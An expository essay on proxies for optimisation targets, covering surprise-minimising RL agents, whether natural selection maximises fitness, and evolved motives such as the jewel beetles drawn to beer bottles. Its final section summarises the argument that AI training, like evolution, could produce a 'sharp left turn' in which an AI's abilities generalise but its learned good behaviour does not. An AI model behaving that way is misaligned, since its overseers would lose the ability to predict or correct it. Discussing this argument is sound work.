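In *SMiRL* (surprise minimising reinforcement learning), Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) built agents that were rewarded only for reaching familiar states. At each step the agent fits a probability model to the states it has seen so far in the episode, and its reward is the log probability of the next state under that model. The agent also receives the model's parameters as input, so it can learn how its present actions change which states will be familiar later.

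This design would not keep an agent out of a dark room, so Berseth and colleagues chose environments that become disordered unless the agent acts. In Tetris, for example, blocks keep falling and fill the board. After 3,000 epochs of training, the agent played almost perfectly and without dying. It did as well as an agent trained directly to avoid death. Other agents learned to dodge fireballs in the video game Doom, and a simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff. Agents rewarded for novelty did worse. They made ever more varied patterns of blocks in Tetris, and the humanoid jumped off the cliff.

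In these environments predictability is a good proxy for survival, since a nearly full Tetris board is both unusual and dangerous. To measure how much this depends on the environment, Berseth and colleagues compared the entropy of the states that different agents visited. In one Doom task, SMiRL had an entropy 43.1 below that of random behaviour, while a novelty-seeking agent was only 0.3 below. In the Atari game Berzerk, SMiRL was 2.9 below random behaviour and the novelty-seeking agent was 17.2 above it. They expected SMiRL to do poorly on most Atari games, because an agent can keep entropy low without learning anything useful when little happens by itself.

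In another task, enemies chased the agent through a house with a safe room behind doors that moved between episodes. SMiRL alone did not explore enough to reach the room. With a bonus for rarely visited states, it learned to search for the doors, accepting more surprise at first for much less later. In the 2012 conversation, Friston says that minimising free energy at every moment also minimises its average over a lifetime. That is not true in the house for an agent that takes the least surprising step each time, because the route to the safe room begins with surprising steps.

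To get a particular behaviour from a surprise minimiser, the experimenters had to supply a prior. They could do this by adding states they chose to the model's history before an episode began. When they added a picture of a box or a checkerboard, the Tetris agent arranged its blocks to resemble the picture.

Others have added SMiRL's reward to an ordinary one. In *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021), an agent that set energy prices in a simulation produced steadier energy use when its reward included a SMiRL term with a weight of about 0.12.

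### The noisy screen

An agent rewarded for surprise has the opposite weakness. A screen of random images stays unpredictable however long the agent watches, so the screen in the table would keep giving it a reward of 3 bits per glance. A corridor in a maze would give it no reward once it had learned what the corridor looked like. The agent would end up idle in front of the screen, just as a surprise minimiser would end up idle in the dark.

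Berseth and colleagues note that novelty-seeking methods have trouble with noisy distractions, while methods that reward an agent for reducing uncertainty about its own model avoid this problem. Rewarding information gain has a similar effect. An agent that already knows a screen shows random images learns nothing from the next one, so it gets no reward for watching.

The two aims can also work together, because SMiRL measures familiarity within one episode, while novelty bonuses usually compare a state with everything the agent has seen. On a simulated treadmill, adding a novelty bonus to SMiRL improved the humanoid's walking gait. On the cliff task, the bonus made no difference because SMiRL had already found a good strategy.

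The entropy measurements suggest how an agent might switch between the aims by itself. It could try both and keep whichever moved entropy further from the level that random behaviour produces. With that rule, it would choose familiarity in the Doom task and novelty in Berzerk. The rule would not protect it from a noisy screen, though, because watching one also raises entropy.

### Active inference agents in 2025 and 2026

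More recent agents mostly rely on stated preferences. According to *Distributional Active Inference* (2026), active inference agents often match classical reinforcement learning on standard benchmarks, but most practical ones still need a learned model of the world and often plan explicitly. *EcoNet* (2025) applies expected free energy to controlling household energy, with agents that weigh reducing uncertainty against achieving their goals.

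*JAXbounce* (2026), a benchmark based on a game like Pong, shows how a designer's goal enters the calculation. The agent's preference is a normal distribution over a collision signal o, with mean 1 and variance σ². At each step the agent simulates a number of plans and carries out the one with the lowest expected free energy. Without the information term, this is

G = E[(o − 1)²] / 2σ² + constant.

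Minimising G is then the same as maximising an ordinary reward that penalises the squared distance from 1. *JAXbounce* describes σ² as controlling how strongly the agent insists on its target. But if the agent simply takes the best plan, σ² matters only when the agent weighs the target against something else, such as information. Otherwise, changing σ² rescales every plan's score without changing which plan is best.

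The score is also an average. A plan that always brings the signal to 0.5 has an expected squared error of 0.25, and so does a plan that brings it to 1 three times in four and leaves it at 0 otherwise. The agent therefore has no preference between missing slightly every time and missing completely a quarter of the time.

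## Natural selection: mean fitness and what individuals maximise

An active inference agent calculates the averages it acts on, whereas nothing in a population of finches calculates the population's mean fitness or compares ways of raising it. Biologists calculate that figure, and selection may or may not raise it. Critics of the free energy principle based their comparison with evolution on the claim that a population maximises fitness on average, so it matters whether that claim is true.

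In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, Birch quotes ecology textbooks that take it for granted that selection maximises fitness, and reports that most population geneticists doubt this can be justified. He distinguishes four claims that this could mean. Two are about the population's mean fitness: evolution reaches equilibrium only where the mean is at a maximum, and selection always increases the mean. The other two are about individuals: evolution reaches equilibrium only where every organism has the best phenotype (body and behaviour) available to it, and selection always moves a population towards such a state. In *Fitness Maximization*, Birch (2017) argues that none of the four claims entails any of the others.

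### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price, who worked at University College London, published an equation that splits the change in a population's average into two parts. Let zᵢ be some trait of parent i, such as a plant's height, and let wᵢ be the number of offspring it leaves. Let Δzᵢ be the average height of its offspring minus its own height. With a bar for the mean over all parents, the change in mean height from one generation to the next is

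Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄.

The covariance term is the part due to selection, and it is positive if taller plants leave more offspring. The other term, the part due to transmission, measures how far offspring differ from their parents, weighted by each parent's number of offspring.

Suppose two plants are 10 cm tall and leave one seedling each, while two others are 20 cm tall and leave three each. Mean height is 15 cm and mean fitness is 2. The covariance between height and fitness is 5, so selection alone would raise mean height by 5/2 = 2.5 cm. But the tall plants' seedlings grow to only 18 cm, which makes the transmission term −1.5 cm. Mean height therefore rises by 1 cm.

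The equation is an identity, so it holds whatever the plants do. We can't use it to predict anything until we know the covariance and the differences between parents and offspring, but it does show what could make mean fitness rise. If the trait z is fitness itself, the selection term becomes Var(w)/w̄, which cannot be negative. Selection on its own therefore raises mean fitness whenever fitness varies, but the total change also depends on transmission.

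### Fisher's theorem

Ronald Fisher, a founder of population genetics, had published a related result in 1930, which he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection and compared to the second law of thermodynamics. Under the theorem, a species' fitness increases at a rate equal to its genetic variance in fitness. Since a variance can't be negative, this seems to imply that mean fitness never falls. Other biologists then found models in which it falls, and Fisher had constructed one himself.

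The theorem depends on what Fisher called the average effect of an allele, or gene variant. Roughly, this is the change in fitness one would expect from giving a random individual one more copy of it. For an individual with alleles i and j, write its fitness as

Wᵢⱼ = βᵢ + βⱼ + ε,

and choose the average effects β that make the squared errors ε as small as possible across the population. The errors average zero, so if Pᵢ is the frequency of allele i, mean fitness is 2ΣPᵢβᵢ. In the next generation both the frequencies and the average effects may have changed, to P′ᵢ and β′ᵢ. The total change in mean fitness is

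ΔW̄ = 2Σ(P′ᵢ − Pᵢ)βᵢ + 2ΣP′ᵢ(β′ᵢ − βᵢ).

The sum on the left is the contribution from changes in the frequencies, with the effects held fixed. The sum on the right is the contribution from changes in the effects. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* gives this same split, exactly, for any number of genes.

*Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear* (Price, 1972) showed that Fisher meant only the sum on the left. That sum equals the additive genetic variance (the variance in fitness that the average effects account for), or that variance divided by mean fitness when generations are separate. Fisher counted everything else as a change in the environment, including changes in climate, crowding, other species and the mix of genes that an allele occurs with. In Price's summary, selection always improves a species for the conditions of an instant earlier, but those conditions keep changing,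 and mean fitness is "about as likely to decrease under natural selection as to increase".

This did not trouble Fisher. He measured fitness as a rate of population growth, which has to stay close to zero in the long run because otherwise the species would die out or overrun the earth.

### Selection that lowers the mean

Suppose animals meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each animal's payoff is the number of offspring it leaves. Two cooperators get 3 each, and two defectors get 1 each. If a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Each offspring has one parent and inherits its behaviour.

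If 90 per cent of the animals cooperate, a cooperator averages 2.7 offspring and a defector 4.6, and mean fitness is 2.89. Defectors leave more offspring, so in the next generation only 84 per cent cooperate and mean fitness falls to 2.815. Fisher's part of this change is +0.112, as the theorem requires. The other part is −0.187, because every animal now meets more defectors. After eight generations fewer than 1 per cent cooperate, and mean fitness approaches 1, the lowest value possible for any mix of the two types.

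At that point each animal is still doing the best it can, since a lone cooperator among defectors would leave no offspring. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no animal could do better by changing its behaviour while the others keep theirs.

Birch argues that in cases like this one, selection itself changes the average effects by changing the frequencies. Birch therefore rejects the view that selection contributed the +0.112 and something else took away 0.187. The philosopher Samir Okasha suggests describing Fisher's part as the effect of selection in a constant environment, with "environment" in Fisher's broad sense. Birch replies that selection can't act in a constant environment of that kind if selection itself changes that environment. This seems right for the animals above, where the loss comes entirely from the spread of the defectors that selection favoured.

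The theorem may still be valuable. The geneticist Warren Ewens interprets Fisher's part as what one can work out without knowing who mates with whom. *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* reports a consensus that the theorem is true but its biological significance is still unclear, and disagrees with that consensus. According to *Defining fitness in an uncertain world*, the biologist Alan Grafen thinks the theorem's point is to combine a definition of fitness with a proof that selection always improves it.

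### When the mean is at its peak and individuals are not

According to Birch, selection raises mean fitness in the standard case, where a single gene affects the trait, mating is random, genotypes differ only in survival, and their fitness doesn't depend on how common they are. The statistician Patrick Moran showed in 1964 that selection may not raise mean fitness when two genes affect the trait, because offspring inherit new combinations of genes, in which an allele that helped a parent may be harmful.

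Sickle-cell disease approximately meets the conditions. One copy of the sickle allele protects against malaria, and two copies cause severe anaemia. Suppose people with one copy have a fitness of 1, people with none 0.9 and people with two 0.2. Selection brings the allele to a frequency of one in nine. At that frequency, 64 of every 81 newborns have no copy, 16 have one and 1 has two. Mean fitness is about 0.91, the highest possible at any frequency of the allele under random mating.

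So mean fitness is at its maximum, yet 65 of the 81 people have a worse phenotype than the other 16, and one of those 65 is gravely ill. The population can't consist only of people with one copy, because a quarter of the children of two such people inherit two copies. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, every individual did its best and the mean was at its lowest.

### One mixture, many populations

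In another standard game, hawk-dove, two animals contest a prize worth 2 extra offspring. If both play hawk, they fight, and the loser suffers an injury that reduces its offspring by 4, so each averages −1. A hawk takes the whole prize from a dove, and two doves get 1 each on average. If a share h of all play is hawk, playing hawk brings 2 − 3h on average and playing dove brings 1 − h. The two are equal when h is one half. Hawk does better below that share and dove does better above it, so selection returns the population to one half.

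An animal then gains an average of 0.5 per contest, but would gain 1 if every animal played dove. Mean fitness is again below its maximum.

The equilibrium fixes how often animals play hawk, but not which animals play it. Half of them could always play hawk and the other half always dove, or every animal could choose at random before each contest. The population could also be a mix, with a third always playing hawk, a third always playing dove, and the rest choosing at random. A biologist who sees an animal play hawk once can predict its next move with certainty if every animal has a fixed habit, but no better than before if every animal chooses at random.

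A mixture of strategies is stable only if its components do equally well, because otherwise the better one would spread. But if they do equally well, selection doesn't determine which individual does what. Only some further fact can determine that. For example, if fighting requires heavy antlers, an animal can't easily switch strategies between contests.

Fisher's argument likewise explains the sex ratio of a population but not the sex ratio of each mother's young. Suppose 20 males and 80 females have 200 young between them. Each young animal has one father and one mother, so males average 10 young and females 2.5. A parent therefore gets four times as many grandchildren from a son as from a daughter, on average, and genes for having sons become more common. If sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, this advantage disappears once the sexes are equally common. Mothers can then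 expect the same number of grandchildren whether they have only sons, only daughters or some of each, so half the mothers might have only sons and the other half only daughters.

Mammals don't do this, because about half of a male's sperm carry each sex chromosome, so each birth is about equally likely to be male or female. Nobody could deduce this fact about how sperm form from the equal numbers of males and females. Equal numbers also don't maximise mean fitness. If one male can father several broods, 20 males and 80 females will produce more young than 50 of each.

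| Example, at equilibrium | Mean fitness | Each individual, given what the others do |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | At its lowest | Does as well as it can |
| Hawk-dove | Below its maximum | Does as well as it can, but other behaviour would do equally well |
| Sex ratio | Usually below its maximum | Does as well as it can, but other behaviour would do equally well |
| Sickle-cell allele | At its maximum | Most have a worse phenotype than the best available |

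### Bet-hedging

All these examples compare average numbers of offspring. When good and bad years affect a whole lineage at once, the trait with the highest average can lose to another trait, for the same reason that players of the multiplicative gamble usually went broke while their mean wealth grew.

Suppose a desert plant's seeds can either germinate or wait in the soil, and wet and dry years are equally likely. A seed that germinates leaves 4 seeds in a wet year and none in a dry one, while a seed that waits is still there the next year. Germinating yields 2 seeds on average and waiting yields 1, so each seed seems to do better by germinating.

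But a lineage whose seeds all germinate dies out in the first dry year. If a share g of its seeds germinates, the lineage grows by a factor of 1 + 3g in a wet year and 1 − g in a dry one. Its long-run growth depends on the product (1 + 3g)(1 − g), which is highest when g is one third. At that share, the lineage doubles in wet years, shrinks by a third in dry ones, and grows by about 15 per cent a year in the long run.

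After ten years, the expected number of descendants of one seed is 1,024 if all seeds germinate every year and about 18 if a third do. The larger figure comes entirely from the one-in-1,024 chance that all ten years are wet. After five wet years and five dry ones, the lineage whose seeds all germinate is extinct, while the one in which a third germinate each year has grown about fourfold.

The outcome depends on all the seeds having the same luck with rain. If rain fell independently on each seed's patch, a large lineage would grow by close to 1 + g every year, and germinating immediately would be best. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* also assumes shared luck when it derives a lineage's long-run growth rate. *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk* reviews earlier work in which an uncertain environment favours a gene that randomises its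 own effects. In the desert plant, such a gene makes a third of the seeds germinate, with chance determining which ones.

The apparent conflict between seed and lineage disappears if individual success is measured as a seed's offspring divided by the whole population's growth factor that year. When a third of seeds germinate, a germinating seed scores 4/2, or 2, in a wet year and 0 in a dry one, an average of 1. A waiting seed scores 1/2 in a wet year and 1 divided by 2/3, or 1.5, in a dry one, which is also an average of 1. Offspring count for more in a dry year because each is a larger share of a smaller population. As in hawk-dove, an individual's choice makes no difference to its average score by this measure, so no seed could do better by switching.

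### Free fitness

Chance can also keep a population away from its fittest type even when fitness is constant and all years are alike. *Entropic Equilibria Selection of Stationary Extrema in Finite Populations* (2015) describes a simple model, the Moran process. At each step, one individual reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and one chosen at random dies. If mutations are rare enough, each new type either takes over or vanishes before the next one appears, so the population nearly always consists of a single type.

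Suppose such a population has 1,001 members, and type B is 0.1 per cent fitter than type A. A single B mutant among As has about a 0.16 per cent chance of taking over, and a single A among Bs has about a 0.06 per cent chance. A neutral mutant would have a 0.1 per cent chance. Selection therefore helps B, but nearly every B mutant's lineage still dies out.

If mutations in the two directions are equally common, the long-run odds that a population is on B are

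(f_B / f_A)^ν,

where f is fitness. *Graph-structured populations elucidate the role of deleterious mutations in long-term evolution* gives the exponent ν as N − 1 for this process, where N is the number of individuals. Here the odds are 1.001¹⁰⁰⁰, or only about 2.7 to 1. Out of many such populations, about 27 per cent would be on the worse type at any moment. With an exponent of 10,000 the odds would be about 22,000 to 1.

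Fitness is therefore not the quantity that goes up. The Japanese biologist Yoh Iwasa identified one that does, in *Free fitness that always increases in evolution* (1988). Let pᵢ be the share of an ensemble of populations that are on type i. For the Moran process, free fitness is

F = Σ pᵢ ln fᵢ − (1/ν) Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

The left-hand sum is average log fitness. The right-hand term, including its minus sign, is the entropy of the ensemble divided by ν, and it is largest when the populations are spread evenly over the types. Suppose A's fitness is 1 and every population starts on type B. As some populations drift to A, average log fitness falls from 0.0010 to 0.0007, while free fitness rises from 0.0010 to 0.0013.

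Sella and Hirsh (2005), in *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, developed the parallel with physics, where free energy is average energy minus temperature times entropy. If −ln f is treated as energy and 1/ν as temperature, F is free energy with its sign reversed. Small populations correspond to high temperatures because chance scatters them more widely. *Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life* accepts the match between log fitness and energy but finds the one between population size and temperature less well justified.

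Free fitness is also close in form to variational free energy. With p* for the steady-state distribution and Z for the sum of all the fᵢ^ν,

−νF = −ln Z + KL(p ‖ p*).

Variational free energy was also the sum of a divergence and a quantity that beliefs can't change. The formula also shows why free fitness never falls. When a random process follows fixed rules, the divergence between its current distribution and its steady state can't grow. But the theorem applies only to the ensemble, so a single population can still lose fitness by drifting from B to A.

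The number of ways to produce a phenotype also affects how often a population has it. Some proteins switch genes on and off by binding to short stretches of DNA. *Biophysics and population size constrains speciation in an evolutionary model* describes how a few DNA sequences bind such a protein well and vastly more bind it less well. Suppose 20 sequences give a slightly worse phenotype for every one that gives the better phenotype. If a population were 2.7 times as likely to have the best sequence as any particular one of the others, it would still have the worse phenotype about 88 per cent of the time.

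Iwasa's method works for any process of this kind with a steady state in which every type has some probability, as long as one defines a suitable "index" for each state. But if a theorist reads the index off the steady state, free fitness is bound to rise, and the theorist can't use it to predict anything new. As with free energy, someone must measure the index separately to make a prediction, for example by comparing the fitness of two types in a laboratory.

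### Grafen's links

Behavioural ecologists usually assume that an animal acts as if it were trying to maximise its own fitness, and ask which behaviour would achieve this. The assumption does not imply anything about what the animal wants. Grafen's formal Darwinism project tries to justify it by connecting the Price equation to the mathematics of rational choice.

Grafen starts from a set of possible phenotypes and a quantity for individuals to maximise. In the simplest version, the quantity is an individual's expected number of offspring relative to the population mean, the measure by which the two kinds of desert seed were equal. There is "scope for selection" if selection could change the average of some inherited score, and "potential for positive selection" if some possible phenotype would spread if it were present. Grafen proves that every individual has an optimal phenotype if and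 only if there is neither scope nor potential. If all individuals are equally far from the optimum, there is potential but no scope. If they differ, each gene's frequency changes by the covariance between the gene and the quantity.

The proofs assume that there is no mutation, inheritance is unbiased and all individuals face the same problem. The original version also excluded social interactions and any dependence of fitness on how common a phenotype is.

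Birch objects that a lack of scope and potential is not the same as an equilibrium. The sickle-cell population is at a stable equilibrium although its members differ in fitness. Conversely, if everyone in a population has one copy of the sickle allele, all have the best phenotype, so there is neither scope nor potential, but half of the next generation will have a worse phenotype. The links also do not imply that a population moves towards an optimum. If three types beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, each can spread in turn forever.

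Okasha and Cedric Paternotte note that any difference in fitness counts as scope for selection, because some hypothetical score will track it even if no real gene does. They suggest the links are better used as a test of what could count as an individual's fitness. Grafen himself drew attention to the sickle-cell problem and granted that it may cast doubt on what the links mean, but he still expects something close to maximisation in general.

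One way to defend that expectation is to take a longer view. The biologist Peter Hammerstein compares an evolving population to a streetcar that makes temporary stops before its final one. The sickle-cell equilibrium would be a temporary stop, ending when a mutation appeared that protected against malaria without causing anaemia. Birch accepts the logic but points out that it needs an environment that stays the same for long enough and genes flexible enough to get round the obstacle, and theory can't guarantee either condition.

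He prefers to infer past conditions from the trait. Selection maximises fitness only under special conditions, so a biologist who finds a nearly optimal trait has evidence that those conditions held in the past, and can look for independent signs that they did. This approach gives up the general claim that selection maximises fitness but keeps most of what ecologists need, since they usually study one trait at a time.

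### What social animals would be maximising

If an animal's success depends on what its neighbours do, it isn't obvious what the animal would be trying to maximise. Lehmann, Alger and Weibull (2015), in *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?*, studied a population divided into patches, where individuals interact with their neighbours. They looked for behaviour that no mutant could displace, and asked what goal an observer would attribute to an individual that behaved this way. In their model, selection maximises a mutant gene's success at invading, but they found no simple and general goal at the level of the individual.

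When selection is weak, individuals behave as if they were playing a Nash equilibrium of a game in which each cares about three things: its own payoff, the payoff everyone would get if all behaved as it does, and how far it is ahead of its neighbours. If an animal in the prisoner's dilemma cared only about the first two, giving weight 1 − k to its own payoff and k to the payoff if all behaved as it does, it would value cooperating with a cooperator at 3 and defecting at 5 − 4k. It would therefore cooperate if k were more than one half. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* explains that economists treat such maximising as a mathematical tool, not as a literal description.

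The most widely used candidate for what individuals maximise is inclusive fitness, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton introduced in 1964. It counts an individual's own offspring, leaving out the effects of its neighbours' particular behaviour, and adds the individual's effects on its relatives' numbers of offspring, each multiplied by that relative's relatedness r to the individual. An altruistic act that reduces the actor's offspring by c and increases a relative's by b raises the actor's inclusive fitness if rb > c.

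Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, concede that other quantities, such as number of offspring, correctly predict changes in gene frequency in a wider range of models. They defend inclusive fitness because it helps biologists understand what a trait is for. *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness* adds that "maximise" should have a restricted meaning, in which a stable behaviour is the one that would spread best as a rare mutant in a population that already behaves that way. Defection is stable in this sense, even though it gave the lowest possible mean fitness.

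Other critics want to replace inclusive fitness altogether. Lutz Fromhage and Michael Jennions argue that it wrongly ignores offspring an animal could not have had without help. On their reading, a termite queen would have no inclusive fitness, because she depends completely on her workers. Fromhage and Jennions propose "folk inclusive fitness", which counts all of an individual's own offspring as well as its effects on relatives.

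Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, reply that the definition leaves out only the ways in which an individual's neighbours differ from the population average, so help that every queen receives still counts. They also argue that selection could lead individuals to maximise a quantity only if the individual fully controls it and selection favours genes that increase it. In their view, the folk version fails both conditions because it includes help from others and so counts some offspring twice.

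Suppose altruists give up 2 offspring each so that their full siblings have 3 more in total. Relatedness is one half, so inclusive fitness changes by 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, and the gene for altruism declines. The folk version of inclusive fitness also counts the help an altruist gets from siblings who carry the same gene, which adds another 1.5 and wrongly predicts that the gene will spread.

Fromhage and Jennions would avoid this by asking what changes if only the actor behaves differently. Help from siblings is then the same whatever the actor does, so it doesn't affect the comparison. But the two measures then rank the actor's options in the same order, and the argument is largely about which offspring to credit to whom.

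A dispersal model used by Wild and West shows that mean fitness may have little to do with which behaviour selection favours. Parents live in groups with a fixed number of places. Their offspring either stay and compete for a place at home or leave for another group, and a share μ of those who leave die on the way. Since the number of places never changes, mean fitness is 1 at every rate of dispersal. Selection still favours leaving, because leaving frees places for relatives.

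In the simplest case, each group has one asexual parent, so all of its offspring are clones. Setting the inclusive-fitness effect to zero then gives a dispersal rate of 1/(1 + μ). If half of those who leave die (μ = 0.5), two thirds of all offspring still leave. Those who leave have an expected success of 0.75 each, compared with 1.5 for those who stay. So those who leave don't maximise their own reproduction, and their deaths don't raise mean fitness. The model doesn't specify which two thirds leave.

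### Traits and the organisms that have them

Much of this dispute stems from the question of what has fitness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* observes that whether Darwin's explanation succeeds depends on what the word means. The explanation would be circular if fitness meant the number of offspring an organism actually leaves, but an expected number of offspring doesn't determine what happens to any one organism.

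Suppose 60 per cent of fast gazelles survive the year and 50 per cent of slow ones do. Speed is the fitter trait, and in a large herd this reliably makes fast gazelles more common. But for one gazelle of each kind, picked at random, there is a 30 per cent chance that only the fast one survives and a 20 per cent chance that only the slow one does. In the remaining half of cases, both survive or both die. What happens to a particular gazelle depends on details such as where it is when a lion comes, which the average survival rate for its trait does not include.

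Some philosophers of biology go further and hold that selection never explains why an individual has the traits it has. Similarly, closing the weakest school each summer explains why the school district's mean mark rose, but it doesn't explain why the best school teaches as well as it does, because that school's teachers never changed.

This is right about a single round of selection but less convincing over many. Suppose an organ needs two mutations, and the second occurs in one birth in a million. If ten animals in each generation are born with the first, one with both will appear about once in 100,000 generations. If selection has spread the first mutation until a million animals in each generation are born with it, one with both will appear about once a generation. Selection then helps explain why there is any animal with the organ, though this particular newborn got the second mutation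 by chance.

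## Evolved motives as proxies for fitness

Selection can build motives in the same way as organs. A taste for sugar or a fear of heights changes what an animal does, which changes how many offspring it leaves. A biologist can therefore treat each motive as a proxy, U, for fitness, V, even though nobody set fitness as a goal. These proxies worked well enough in the environments where they evolved, but many animals now live in different environments.

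### Why animals want food and not fitness

Suppose that everything sweet in a forest is ripe fruit, and that ripe fruit is the best food there. One monkey likes sweetness. Another wants energy and has learned that sweet fruit supplies it. A third wants as many descendants as possible and reasons that it must eat well to have them. All three eat the same fruit and leave the same number of young, so selection can favour eating the fruit but cannot favour one of these motives over the others.

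Selection can still favour the motive that takes less computation. The third monkey has to predict how each meal will affect its survival, its mating and its offspring's chances, whereas the first only has to taste the food. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a dialogue between the pseudonymous writer TekhneMakre and Jacob Cannell, Cannell argues that a brain which reasoned everything out from the goal of fitness would fail miserably on that much power. A wish for descendants is also useless to an animal that can't work out which acts produce them.

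Slow feedback is another obstacle. Suppose a bird's nests succeed 60 per cent of the time in thorn bushes and 50 per cent of the time in trees. It would take nearly 400 nests of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, and a bird that nests once a year might have only five in its lifetime. But in a large population, an inherited liking for thorn bushes will usually spread once it is established, because its carriers leave a fifth more young. A bird can therefore inherit a preference that it would have too few nests to learn for itself.

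John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, described organisms as executers of adaptations rather than maximisers of fitness. An animal follows its evolved rule whether or not the rule still improves its fitness. Ecologists use a similar idea, "Darwinian algorithms", which *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* describes as cognitive programs that selection shaped in past environments and that may work badly in new ones.

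Most animals have many such rules. In *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) point out that the hypothalamus, a brain region, has separate circuits for goals such as feeding, drinking and mating. They argue that these goals approximate fitness better in balance than when one dominates, as in addiction. This fits the results on proxies that omit attributes, since an animal that pursued food alone would sacrifice whatever its other drives protect. But balance helps only if some drive covers the thing at risk. Seabirds, for example, have no drive to avoid plastic, and according to *Evolution of the polycrisis* they can't tell marine plastic from plankton by its cues.

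### Bottles, eggs and roads

In September 1981, at Dongara in Western Australia, two entomologists saw male jewel beetles trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The males normally fly a metre or two above the ground looking for the large, flightless females (Crew, *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle*). In *Beetles on the Bottle*, Gwynne and Rentz (1983) suggested that the males were responding to the colour of the glass and to the way small bumps on it reflected light, much as a beetle's pitted surface does.

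The two men then set out four bottles on open ground. Within 30 minutes two of the bottles had attracted beetles, and a total of six males mounted them. All six stayed until the researchers removed them. KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013), which quotes the researchers' account, adds that one male held on while ants bit his genitals.

This is mainly an extremal failure. A male that preferred large, brown, shiny partners did well as long as only females looked like that, but a bottle has these features to a greater degree than any female. A male on a bottle is not fertilising eggs, and the ants may injure him, so his fitness probably falls. But a half-hour test with six males can't show how many offspring they lost, or whether the population suffered.

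A supernormal stimulus is an artificial object that triggers a response more strongly than the natural one does. Some birds, for example, will leave their own eggs to sit on a much larger dummy. Real eggs were never that large, so a preference for larger eggs needed no upper limit. These experiments test which egg a bird prefers, not how many young it raises. The loss of fitness is clearer when a common cuckoo chick exploits another bird's urge to feed a begging mouth, usually after pushing the host's own eggs out of the nest.

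Roads and buildings can have a similar effect by accident. Some aquatic insects find water by the polarised light it reflects, and *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection* describes how they lay their eggs on artificial surfaces that reflect this light more strongly than streams do. This too is an extremal case. The eggs die, and an insect that lays only once can't learn from the mistake.

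### Birds that prefer the worse habitat

An animal is in an ecological trap if it prefers a habitat where its fitness is lower than it would be in another available habitat. To show this, researchers have to measure both the animal's preference and its fitness in each habitat. In *Maladaptive Habitat Selection of a Migratory Passerine Bird in a Human-Modified Landscape*, Hollander, Van Dyck and colleagues (2011) measured both for red-backed shrikes breeding in southern Belgium, where some nest on farmland and others in clearings where foresters have felled blocks of spruce.

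Over three springs, the researchers recorded when males arrived at 118 possible sites. On average, males settled in the clearings more than three days earlier than on farmland, and higher-quality males settled there earlier. Yet pairs on farmland were more likely to raise at least one chick, and they had larger broods and chicks in better condition. Since the better males preferred the clearings, differences between the birds should have made breeding look more successful there.

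Before farming, shrikes may have bred in gaps that storms and fires opened in natural forest. If so, this is a causal failure, because foresters now produce the cue, open ground among trees, without whatever made the natural gaps good places to breed.

Fitness fell in the sense that a male in a clearing could have expected more young on farmland. Whether the whole population loses depends on how crowded it is. Suppose the farmland has room for 50 pairs that raise 3 young each, and the clearings have room for 50 pairs that raise 2 each. If there are 60 pairs and no clearings, the farmland fills up and produces 150 young. If the same 60 pairs fill the clearings first, they raise only 130. With 100 pairs, both habitats are full and produce 250 young, compared with 150 from farmland alone, so the clearings help even though every male prefers the worse habitat. In the model in *Evaluating the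 metapopulation consequences of ecological traps* (Hale, Treml and Swearer, 2015), traps do the most damage when they are very attractive, greatly reduce fitness and make up a large share of the available habitat.

Selection may be slow to correct such a preference. In *Trapped by habitat choice*, Mortier and Bonte (2020) selected spider mites for their choice of host plant over ten generations. The mites kept choosing cucumber over tomato, although this choice had become maladaptive by the end. Ten generations is a short time, but the experiment shows that a trap can arise through a population's own adaptation, without any change in the plants.

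### Sugar and contraception

*Evolution of the polycrisis* notes that researchers more often speak of evolutionary mismatch than of traps when the species is human. One example is eating too much sugar. Sweet food was scarce for most of human history, so a taste for it did little harm. People can now eat far more of it than they could when the taste evolved, which makes this an extremal failure. This harms their health, but it is less clear that it reduces their fitness. Much of the illness comes after people have had their children, and plentiful food has also kept many people alive long enough to have children.

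Contraception is an example of causal failure in a proxy for fitness. Sexual desire led to children because sex led to conception, and contraceptives break that link without changing the desire. A couple who stop at two children will usually have lower fitness than if they had raised four. The human population has nevertheless grown from about one billion in 1800 to more than eight billion.

Birth control is not entirely new either. Cannell, in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), dates forerunners of the condom to at least 5,000 years ago. Parents also limited their families by infanticide and neglect, though these burden a mother much more than a contraceptive does because she has already been through pregnancy and birth.

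People accept substitutes for only some of the things they want. A reader of *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, points out that most people would happily eat calorie-free sweets, but that a pill that gave them the joys of parenthood without a child sounds deeply wrong. This suggests that some evolved motives concern the state of the world and not just a sensation. Such motives are harder to satisfy by accident with the wrong object, although wanting a child is still different from wanting as many descendants as possible.

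### The argument from evolution to AI

Some writers on AI see human evolution as a warning. Selection favoured fitness in our ancestors for millions of years and eventually produced a general intelligence. Yet people didn't begin to pursue fitness when they came to understand it. Nate Soares, whose version TekhneMakre and Cannell discuss, expects something similar in AI. He thinks a system's abilities may suddenly extend to many new tasks while the good behaviour it learned in training does not, a change he calls the "sharp left turn".

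The argument works only if selection had a single target, people don't pursue that target, and training an AI system resembles selection in the relevant ways.

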